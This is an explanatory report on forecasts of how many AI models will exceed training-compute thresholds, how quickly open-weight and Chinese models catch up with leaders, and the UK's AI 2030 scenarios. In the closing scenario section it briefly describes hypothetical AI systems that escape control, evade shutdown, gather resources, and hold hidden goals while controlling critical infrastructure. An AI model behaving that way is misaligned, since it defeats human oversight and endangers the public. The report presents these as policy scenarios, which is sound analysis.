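The width of the forecast comes almost entirely from uncertainty about the largest-model share. Nine in ten of the shares that Kumar and Manning draw should lie between about 6.8% and 37%. If the share is 37% in every year from 2025 to 2028, adding the formula's results to the 23 models in the simulation at the end of 2024 gives 92 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. If the share is 6.8% in every year, the total is 300. This range is about as wide as the published interval of 103 to 306.

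Growth in computing power matters much less, because the formula uses its logarithm. Halving training compute would mean only about four fewer new models a year above a fixed threshold. This is reassuring, since the 4.1 figure depends on a subjective weighting.

Kumar and Manning use the largest model's share of training compute as a measure of market concentration. If the largest model took 50% of training compute, at most two developers could train one that big, compared with 20 if it took 5%. The actual number may be lower because a developer can train several large models in a year. At a share of 16%, six developers could train one such model each, or two could train three each. The forecast of 15 models a year is therefore compatible with only two or three developers surviving, provided that each developer releases many large models.

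The paper also reports what happens to the count when other assumptions change:

| Assumption | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| Main forecast | 165 (103–306) |
| All largest-model shares from 5% to 50% equally likely | 137 (88–287) |
| Growth estimate: only 10% of the weight on the historical rate | 150 (88–268) |
| Growth estimate: half of the weight on the historical rate | 195 (115–363) |
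| Training gets 90% of computing in 2025 and 70% afterwards | 221 (132–380) |
| Smaller models get much more of the training compute | 359 (205–637) |

The training shares of 70% to 90% come from GATE, an economic model by Epoch. Kumar and Manning think GATE may count experiments as training, which would explain part of the gap between its figures and their 40%.

The last row shows the largest effect. In that run, each tenfold decrease in model size reduces the total compute spent on models of that size by a factor of about four instead of ten. Each smaller model needs only a tenth as much compute, so the number of models increases about two and a half times at each step. Kumar and Manning included the run because the database probably misses many small models. They also report a milder version, but its figures match the GATE run's in every cell, probably because of a copying error.

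### What the test on past years proves

Kumar and Manning tested the method by retrodiction, running it on the years 2020 to 2023 and comparing the results with the database. They did this for three fixed and three moving thresholds, and all 24 observed counts fell inside the 90% intervals. They call this considerable evidence that the intervals for future years will be reliable.

The simulation's success on past years is weaker evidence than it looks, because those years are among the ones used to choose its parameters. Some of the intervals are also so wide that the actual count was likely to fall inside them. For 2023, the interval for models above 10²³ FLOP ran from 36 to 128, and the database had 54. In four of the twelve fixed-threshold tests, the simulation correctly gave zero models, but nobody was close to training one that large.

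The retrodiction also used a different assumption about concentration from the forecast. For past years, Kumar and Manning treated every largest-model share between 5% and 50% as equally likely. For the forecast, they used a distribution that favours low shares, because they expected more developers at the frontier. The retrodiction therefore did not test the forecast's assumption about this share, which accounts for most of the uncertainty.

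The count for 2024 is a better check, because the fitted data did not include that year. The simulation put 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of the year, and Epoch had found 24. But Kumar and Manning had given the simulation the training compute of the year's largest model (GPT-4o, at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP), which is one of the hardest things to predict.

Another problem is that the database contains only notable models, whereas a law with a compute threshold applies to obscure ones too. It covers the frontier well but smaller models badly. By the end of 2028, 10²⁵ FLOP will be about three orders of magnitude below the largest model, if the forecast is right. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) warns that for a threshold this far below the largest model, the true number could be at least four times as high. At least 324 models were probably above 10²³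 FLOP in May 2025, but only 84 of them were notable and had a compute estimate.

A fourfold error at 10²⁵ FLOP seems too pessimistic. Training a model with 10²³ FLOP costs a few hundred thousand dollars, too little for it to qualify as notable on cost alone. Training one with 10²⁵ FLOP costs a hundred times as much, and should still cost more than $1 million even after several years of falling chip prices. Such a model would belong in the database if Epoch heard about it and could estimate its cost. However, the forecast is still more likely to be too low than too high at this threshold, as Kumar and Manning say.

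### A second projection from the same data

Epoch AI published its own projection in May 2025, a month after Kumar and Manning. It starts from the largest training run instead of the total. Epoch multiplies the cost of the largest cluster of chips by the computing power that a dollar buys and by the length of a training run. It then extends the trend in the number of notable models a year and draws a size for each of them from the historical distribution. There are three scenarios:

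| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| New notable models in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, models with over 10% of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| All models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Epoch added up the electricity that all the training runs would need to check that its scenarios were physically possible. The first versions needed too much, so Epoch cut the cost of the largest cluster by about a third in the median scenario and by half in the aggressive one. The aggressive scenario still needs around 700 gigawatts for training in 2030, while central estimates of worldwide demand from all AI data centres are around 100 gigawatts. Epoch calls this plausible but unlikely. Kumar and Manning did not check their projections against electricity demand.

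The two forecasts are close for 2026 and 2027 but differ more for 2028. Epoch's median forecast is about 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of 2026 and 30 at the start of 2027, while Kumar and Manning forecast 7 and 24. For the start of 2028, Epoch forecasts 80 and Kumar and Manning forecast 47. This is probably because Epoch assumes that the number of notable models will keep growing by 18% a year, and many of the additional models fall between 10²⁶ FLOP and the frontier.

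The forecasts also make similar assumptions about how concentrated training compute will be. In Epoch's median scenario, all training runs together use about five times as much compute as the largest run, so the largest model's share is about 20%. The approximation above then gives 11 or 12 models near the frontier, close to Epoch's own input of 11. Both groups worked from the same database, so this agreement isn't independent confirmation.

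Epoch's test on past years is stricter than Kumar and Manning's, because Epoch fitted the trends only to data up to a cutoff and then predicted a later year. With data up to 2022, the predicted numbers of new models in 2024 were off by five on average across the four highest thresholds. With data up to 2019, they were off by 8.5. However, the test extended the trend in training compute directly and did not use the estimates of investment, so it provides little evidence about whether those estimates are right.

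### The score so far

In June 2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and 22 more that might have been. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of that year was 45 models, with an interval of 32 to 64, so the list was already just inside the interval with half the year left. It had grown by nine models since the end of 2024, and at that pace it would have reached about 42 by December, close to the median.

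The forecast for models above 10²⁶ FLOP looked too high at that point. Only two models on the list had estimates above that threshold: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10²⁶, an estimate Epoch labels as speculative. Kumar and Manning expected seven such models by the end of the year and Epoch expected ten, so developers would have had to release several more in six months.

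Earlier projections had also put the largest training runs too early. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) calculated that the top models would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 if training compute kept growing fourfold a year. Grok-3 was the first to do so, in February 2025. The same calculation implied models above 10²⁷ FLOP by 2026. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch estimated that the next pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would come no earlier than 2027.

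You's reason was a shortage of chips. He estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025 and that a training run of that size would have needed at least 200,000, probably more. One model would have used around half of the company's chips for three months, when customers and researchers also needed them. If he is right, Kumar and Manning's median of two models above 10²⁷ by the end of 2026 is too high, although their interval includes zero.

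The effect on the rest of the forecast depends on how developers use the computing power that doesn't go into giant runs. If they train more models of moderate size, the largest-model share falls and the model count rises. If they use it for experiments and serving customers, less is left for training released models, so the count falls.

AI developers appear to spend more on computing for experiments than for final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on computing for research and development with the cost of the final training runs of their released models. Those runs made up about 10% of the spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, also Chinese. The totals exclude the cost of serving customers, so the final runs' share of all computing spending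 was even lower.

These shares are well below the 40% that Kumar and Manning assume, but the error may not affect their results much. The results match a calculation that starts from the training compute in the database for 2023, so they depend on whether the share has changed since then. The comparison is also rough, since Denain and Wu measured money rather than operations. Experiments often leave chips idle, so a dollar spent on them buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final run.

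More recent data also suggest somewhat slower growth than either forecast assumed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, reports that worldwide AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. Using 3.3 instead of 4.1 in the approximate formula lowers the projected number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2028 from about 164 to 144, which is well inside the published interval.

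In the same survey, the number of notable models fell from 119 in 2023 to 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025, whereas Epoch's median scenario depends on the number growing. Epoch believes that earlier declines in its database were mostly due to models being added late, since a paper can take years to collect 1,000 citations. The latest figures may rise for the same reason, but for now they are closer to the conservative scenario, in which the yearly number grows by only three or four.

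### Missing data on training compute

Nobody can check these forecasts precisely, because developers no longer publish the figures that outsiders use to calculate training compute. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts, training data size and training duration for several of their largest models.

Epoch AI labels each estimate on its June 2025 list by how reliable it is. Of the 33 estimates, nine are high-precision, 14 are low-precision and ten are speculative. For eight of the speculative ones, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch gives no figure. It includes them because they perform well and their developers have enough chips to train at that scale.

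When a developer discloses too little about a language model, Epoch often estimates the model's training compute from its test results. For each test, it fits a curve to the scores of models with known training compute, then uses the curve to convert the undisclosed model's score into a compute estimate. To check this method, Epoch hid the known figures one at a time and estimated each from the others. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5 was 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so an error of average size could mean that the true figure is above 10²⁶. With only a few models expected above that threshold by the end of 2025, one or two such errors could change whether the forecast is judged correct.

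The method doesn't work for reasoning models, because their scores depend on the extra computing they do when they answer a question as well as on training. Epoch does not use the method for them. As more developers release reasoning models, outsiders can measure a smaller share of frontier models.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, also seems to have broken the pattern of newer models using more training compute. Each earlier generation of GPT used around a hundred times as much as the one before, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier. This is an inference, since OpenAI has not confirmed it.

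Pre-training had usually taken about a hundred times as much compute as post-training, the further training that turns a pre-trained model into a useful product. In late 2024, researchers found ways to teach models to reason in post-training. Epoch estimates that this let developers cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch's example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could match that performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

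OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But that would have taken more experiments and more specialised training data, and competition from Anthropic and others left little time. Epoch thinks OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. The company's total spending on computing for research still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

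Epoch expected the pause to be short because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon use as much compute as pre-training. After that, better models would again need larger runs. Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but said that shortages of good training data might prevent this.

Kumar and Manning predict how many models will exceed a given amount of compute, and one smaller model like GPT-5 hardly changes that number. GPT-5 is a bigger problem for regulators who use the forecasts, because they care about the count on the expectation that the most capable models will be among the largest. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, although the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run could therefore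 miss some of the most capable models. For example, a tenth of Grok-3's compute is 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than Epoch's estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The definition of training compute is also unclear. Some developers probably use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one. It is similarly unclear what counts as a separate model. Epoch counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model in its projection because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. A regulator that counted every released variant would find more models than either forecast predicts, even if both were right about the number of large training runs.

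## Estimating how fast followers catch up with the leaders

A regulator can use the number of frontier developers to work out how many companies to supervise, but not how long supervising them will be enough. If a leading developer builds a model that can break into computer systems, a law can require it to test the model, restrict access and warn the people who run those systems. But the law may not apply to a developer in another country that builds an equally capable model eight months later. The catch-up lag therefore limits how long rules on a few leaders can keep a dangerous capability from spreading.

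Defenders need that time. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* lists an example from October 2026. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. With enough warning, a browser maker can shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it.

### The access effect and the performance effect

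In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) attribute the spread of capabilities to the falling cost of training. The cost of training a model to correctly classify 93% of the images in a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, because chips provided more computing power per dollar and better algorithms needed fewer operations.

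If i is the money a developer invests in training compute, the performance p of its model is:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts dollars into operations and depends on the hardware, while f_a converts operations into performance and depends on the algorithms. Both improve over time, which has two effects:

- The access effect: a given performance costs less to reach, so more developers can reach it.
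- The performance effect: a given investment buys a better model, so developers who were already ahead move further on.

Suppose a large developer is the first to train a model with some dangerous capability. Training becomes more efficient, so a mid-sized company can afford to do the same a few years later, and eventually an individual can. But the large developer has been using the same efficiency gains, and by then it has capabilities that neither of them can reach. Followers can therefore acquire all of the leader's earlier capabilities without narrowing the gap.

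Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest developers addresses the most severe risks, at least for a time, because those developers usually meet new dangers first. Leaders can also use their better models for defence, for example to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. But in biology, for example, even a very good model may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one. The lead also shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling, since further efficiency gains then help only the followers.

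The basic model assumes that everyone's investment stays constant and their efficiency gains are the same. In practice, the leaders have raised their spending faster than others and stopped publishing their methods, which lengthens the lag. Theft and open-weight releases shorten it, because followers who have the weights do not need to train the model themselves.

### The catch-up formula

Pilz and colleagues describe the direction of these effects but not their speed. For a rough estimate, suppose a leader first reaches a capability with C operations, and the compute needed for it falls by a factor g each year. After t years it takes C/gᵗ. A follower who can afford only C/B gets there when gᵗ equals B, so:

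t = ln B / ln g

| Follower's compute | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 of the leader's | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |
| 1/100 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |
| 1/1,000 | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 2.5 years | 1.7 years |

At g = 3, a follower with a tenth as much compute as another waits 2.1 years longer, not ten times as long. For the same reason, a compute cap in a treaty could hold back a capability only for a limited time.

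The table assumes that the follower's compute stays the same. If it instead grows by a factor h each year, the lag becomes ln B / (ln g + ln h). Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of computing power per dollar about every two years, which makes h about 1.4 for a follower on a constant budget. When g = 3, this growth shortens the lag of a follower with 1/100 of the leader's compute from 4.2 years to 3.2. If the follower's compute grows fourfold a year, the lag is 1.9 years. If the leader's compute also grows fourfold a year, the follower stays 1.9 years behind indefinitely, which illustrates the performance effect.

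### Estimates of g

The lowest of the main estimates comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho and colleagues fitted statistical models to language models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which makes g about 2.7, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two similar figures: a guess of about 4 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about 3 that Gundlach and colleagues derived from the falling prices of open models.

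Epoch's later estimate, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), is about 6. The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The paper combines Epoch's compute estimates with scores on an index that averages ten common tests. For each score, the researcher picked out the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to show how fast the minimum compute was falling.

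The median of these lines is g = 16, and a subjectively weighted average is about 60. The lines range from 2 to about 30,000, so neither figure is very reliable. The researcher expected a value of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

In the comments on the LessWrong version, a critic objected that the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had probably used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. When the researcher removed both models, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the objection. The critic still thought the figures were too high, because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests and newer models use more compute when they answer, but agreed that 3 was too low and made a forecast for the following year that implied about 13.

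The estimates differ largely because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues measured improvements in pre-training. MIRI's researcher measured how cheaply somebody could reproduce a capability that already existed, by any method, including better post-training and copying from a stronger model. Reproduction is what matters for the spread of dangerous capabilities, so the true g for this purpose is probably well above 3. Three other problems affect all of the estimates:

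- The level of performance. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that easy targets make algorithms look less important, because older methods could also reach them with a little more compute. Hard targets have the opposite effect.
- The size of the model. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a decade of progress that earlier work put at a factor of 22,000 may have been worth only a factor of 20 for a model trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP. Over ten years, these are equivalent to a g of 2.7 and 1.35. No useful chatbot is that small, but the result suggests that the formula is too optimistic about how soon the poorest followers will catch up.
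- The role of data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gain may come from better training data, and warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

Other researchers measure the lag directly, by testing a follower's model and looking for the date when the leaders' models were equally good. Most compare open-weight models with closed ones.

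Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. Its earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months.

Epoch's rule favors the followers because it treats an open model as level with an older leader if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of random resamples of the test results. A model that has taken few tests has an uncertain score, so it meets this threshold more easily. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the leader's, the estimated lag grows from four months to six.

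In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which estimates that these models trail the frontier by four to seven months in their ability to attack computer systems. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also ran both models through a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives simulations less weight because it has fewer of them than short tasks, and because a model can get stuck through poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

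AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the lag it measures has narrowed. The lag on Epoch's general measure has widened slightly, and in October 2026 Epoch found a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities for GLM-5.3. Together, the studies don't show a clear trend.

### The gap between the United States and China

The best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, so comparing China with the United States involves many of the same models as comparing open models with closed ones. The main official estimates come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. Its abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.

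CAISI uses a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and rescales the abilities so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a typical task were therefore about 14 times as high.

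Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model comparable to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. On cyber tasks, CAISI found it comparable to Opus 4.6, as AISI had on its own short tasks.

| Study | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed models, general ability | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 (6 under the stricter rule) |
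| CAISI, May 2026 | Best Chinese and American models, general ability | 8 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber | 4–7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, general ability | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, cyber | 4 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber | 6–7 |

CAISI is an American agency, so it has an interest in how Chinese models compare with American ones. It reduced the risk of bias by choosing its tests before seeing the results, and it ran the Chinese models on its own servers with the settings their developers recommend.

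The fastest follower also keeps changing. CAISI rated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking as the most capable Chinese model in November 2025. DeepSeek took the lead in April 2026, and Z.ai probably had the best open-weight model in June. A dangerous capability begins to spread when the first follower reaches it, so having more followers can shorten the lag even if none of them speeds up.

### Why tests can understate the gap

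CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind the leading models, but the estimate would have been two months on the tests that DeepSeek itself reported. The difference between the two sets of tests is largest on programming. V4 Pro solved 74% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a public test, against 81% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, but not to a test they haven't seen. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private tests more broadly and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

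Easy tests hide differences too. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one of CAISI's mathematics tests and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, so the test can't measure how much better GPT-5.5 is. Comparisons also leave out models that leading developers have not released.

Some errors make the gap look too large. People who run private tests on open models often use outside hosting companies, and if a company's copy is badly configured, it performs worse than the original. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't try to get the best performance out of them.

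A measured lag also describes the past. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), by a programmer who posts as yaroslavvb, gives GLM-5.2 a lag of 3.4 months, the time between a closed model reaching 51 on a general index and GLM-5.2 matching that score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, and nobody can measure how long followers need to reach that level until one of them does.

This matters most after a sudden jump. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed some of the largest increases in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warns that the four-to-seven-month lag does not predict when open models will match them. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into an attack, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points and Mythos Preview earned 57%. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, but The Decoder's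 *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was still far behind. CAISI cautions that its overall cyber score for Kimi K3 rests on this one test of 41 tasks.

### Comparing the formula with the measured lags

For a follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute, the formula gives a lag of one to four years, much longer than the measured lags of three to eight months. One reason is that the best followers have more compute than that. Epoch's data include estimates of training compute, so we can also work backwards from pairs of models to the g that each pair implies:

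| Leader | Follower | Leader's compute ÷ follower's | Months between releases | Implied g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 | 6.4 | 21.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.8 | 8.5 | 15 |
| GPT-5 | Kimi K2.5 | 11 | 5.7 | 170 |
| Grok 4 | Kimi K2.5 | 86 | 6.6 | 3,200 |

The figure for GPT-4 is a minimum, because DeepSeek-V3 scored well above GPT-4 and a smaller model may have matched GPT-4 earlier. The two rows for GPT-5 differ because they rely on different tests. CAISI judged V4 Pro to be level with GPT-5, while Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index, close to GPT-5's 150. Dating a match three months too early because the test is lenient can raise the implied g tenfold.

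The formula also assumes that the leader needed all the compute it used, but xAI may have used far more than necessary for Grok 4. Epoch calls its compute estimates for both Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. The formula is more useful for showing how the lag depends on compute and efficiency than for predicting when a particular follower will catch up.

A follower can match a model above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act while staying below the threshold itself, as in the second row. Epoch estimates that training V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold, whereas GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵.

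### What distillation contributes

A follower that uses distillation trains its model on a stronger model's answers. It benefits from the other developer's experiments and training but pays only for the answers. Estimates of the follower's training compute leave out the compute used to develop the stronger model, so both g and the follower's efficiency look higher than they would if it had worked alone.

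None of the lag measurements separates distillation from other advantages of coming second. MIRI's researcher points out that a follower also knows the capability is possible and may know how the leader achieved it. Leaders can lengthen the lag by withholding their best models or blocking customers who collect answers in bulk if followers depend mainly on distillation, but these measures will achieve little if followers depend on published research and their own engineering.

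Distillation also has limits, since a follower can't copy answers that the leader's model doesn't give. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at cyber attacks. This would make sense if leading models refuse many such requests, but a shortage of compute or specialised data could also explain the weakness.

### What DeepSeek's release showed about the cost of catching up

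In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model built on its V3 model. Training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Epoch. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek estimated that the computing for the training run cost about $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at $2 each. The estimate for GPT-4 was over $100 million.

The release showed that a company with much less compute than the American leaders could train a better model than GPT-4 less than two years after GPT-4 came out. This fit the existing trend. DeepSeek-V3 implies a g of at least 2.8, almost exactly the rate that Ho and colleagues had estimated from models up to 2023. Anyone who had used their figure in the formula would have expected a model like V3 at about that time.

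The speed of R1's arrival was more surprising. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* notes that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, while R1 came only four months after o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. A new training method that does not need a giant training run can evidently spread much faster than the formula suggests.

But catching up costs more than one run. If final runs took the same share of research computing at DeepSeek as at the two Chinese developers that Denain and Wu studied, DeepSeek's total spending on research computing was four to eight times the cost of the final run, not counting salaries. DeepSeek's low prices for customers are even weaker evidence of the cost of catching up, because they also depend on running costs and on how much profit the company wanted.

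DeepSeek also did not reach the frontier in general. In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models performed worse than American ones, were less secure and cost more. The cost result had partly reversed by May 2026, when DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) go further in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claiming that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but they contrast R1 with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which can do many of the programming and multi-step tasks that drove the growth of Anthropic's revenue. If they are roughly right, the test scores of early 2025 made the lag in practical work look shorter than it was.

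## Building sets of scenarios from a few uncertainties

The measured lags describe the recent past, but a new law may still apply in 2030. By then followers could be two months or two years behind the leaders, and the trends cover too little time to show which. Governments and think tanks therefore write several contrasting scenarios and check their policies against each. They usually choose a few important uncertainties, then combine the possible outcomes into complete scenarios.

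### How the UK built its first set

The UK's scenarios began as preparation for the AI Safety Summit that the country hosted in November 2023. More than 70 experts contributed to the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which the office built in four steps:

1. Researchers and workshop participants listed 27 factors that matter for the future of AI and are hard to predict. The office grouped them into five "critical uncertainties": capability, ownership and access, safety, use, and geopolitics.
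2. For each uncertainty, the office described two extreme but plausible outcomes in 2030. On ownership, for example, either large technology companies control the models, or many start-ups and open-source developers have their own.
3. Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The office removed those that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted to help choose five that were diverse and interesting.
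4. The office wrote a narrative for each of the five, putting back the detail that a choice between two extremes leaves out.

The third step uses morphological analysis, a method for problems with many factors that nobody can measure. People judge whether pairs of outcomes can occur together instead of judging whole futures. The ten outcomes form 40 pairs across different uncertainties, and ruling out one pair removes eight of the 32 combinations. Judging pairs is much less work when there are more uncertainties and levels. Six uncertainties with five levels each would produce 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs.

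The weakness of this method is that it either allows a pair of outcomes or rules it out, and can't mark a pair as only less likely. The experts thought that high capability fits best with control by large companies, which would have driven the progress, and that low capability fits best with open access, because smaller developers could catch up. Two of the final five scenarios go against these tendencies. "Unpredictable Advanced AI" has very capable open-source models, and "AI Disappoints" has weak models under tight control. Including such cases makes the set a harder test of policy, but the five scenarios should not be read as the most likely futures, because the experts voted for variety.

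### The 2026 revision

For its June 2026 scenarios, the Government Office for Science made job losses a sixth uncertainty and scored each one from 1 to 5. It recounts the elimination and vote of 2023 but describes no new round of either. The new set seems to come mainly from revising the old one, with help from new research, workshops and peer review. The scores for capability, distribution (how widely frontier development is spread and how accessible the models are) and security changed as follows:

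| 2023 scenario | Capability / access / safety | 2026 scenario | Capability / distribution / security |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 / 1 / 4 | Slow Burn | 1 / 3 / 4 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 / 5 / 2 | Open Frontier | 1 / 5 / 2 |
| None | | Augmented Growth | 3 / 3 / 5 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 / 1 / 5 | Transformation Economy | 3 / 1 / 4 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 / 1 / 4 | Take-Off | 5 / 2 / 1 |
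| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 / 5 / 1 | Merged into Take-Off | |

The capability scores from 2023 and 2026 are not comparable, because the ends of the scale moved. In 2023, a 1 meant a system that answers requests under human oversight. AI agents had passed that point by 2026, so a 1 now means a system substantially more capable than those of 2026. The scores are also rough. For example, Slow Burn gets a 3 for distribution in its narrative but a 2 in the annex that explains the changes.

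### Who controls frontier AI in three of the scenarios

| | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress | Slows after 2028 | Slows after 2028 | Accelerates as AI automates AI research |
| Who leads | The US, narrowly, with China increasingly competitive | Many American, European and Chinese companies | A partnership between the US government and leading US companies, with China close behind |
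| Open-weight models | Have narrowed the gap | Nearly match closed models | Fall further behind as major developers stop releasing them |
| Safety | Some accidents and many cyberattacks, but defences generally keep pace | Attackers generally outpace defenders, and some AI systems escape control | The leading system has hidden goals and controls critical infrastructure |

AI share prices fall in 2028 in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier. In Slow Burn, many start-ups fail while the large technology companies survive. In Open Frontier, businesses have already moved to cheap open-weight models, which lowers the value of the frontier developers and sets off the wider fall. A competitive market emerges afterwards. Both outcomes are possible in the entry model, depending on how the cost of a competitive model changes.

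The two scenarios describe almost identical AI capabilities, and investors cut spending on safety research in both. The difference in safety therefore comes mostly from the scenarios' assumptions about open models and about the balance between attack and defence. In Open Frontier, rogue systems manage to gather resources, evade shutdown and improve themselves, which is hard to believe because the scenario's AI systems still need occasional human help and struggle with open-ended tasks.

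In this set of scenarios, a concentrated frontier doesn't always come with poor safety. In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold nearly the whole market and open-weight models trail by about 18 months, but AI systems generally do what their operators intend. Open Frontier combines openness with other problems, and Take-Off does the same with concentration, so a reader who compared only those two might conclude that openness and concentration are both dangerous in themselves.

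The office also published findings about concentration that are not part of the scenarios. In 2023 it thought a few large technology companies would probably dominate frontier AI for the next few years, with more potential for change in the longer term. In 2026 it expected their dominance to continue or increase towards 2030. The findings do not strictly conflict, because "longer term" could mean after 2030, but the later one gives much less reason to expect change.

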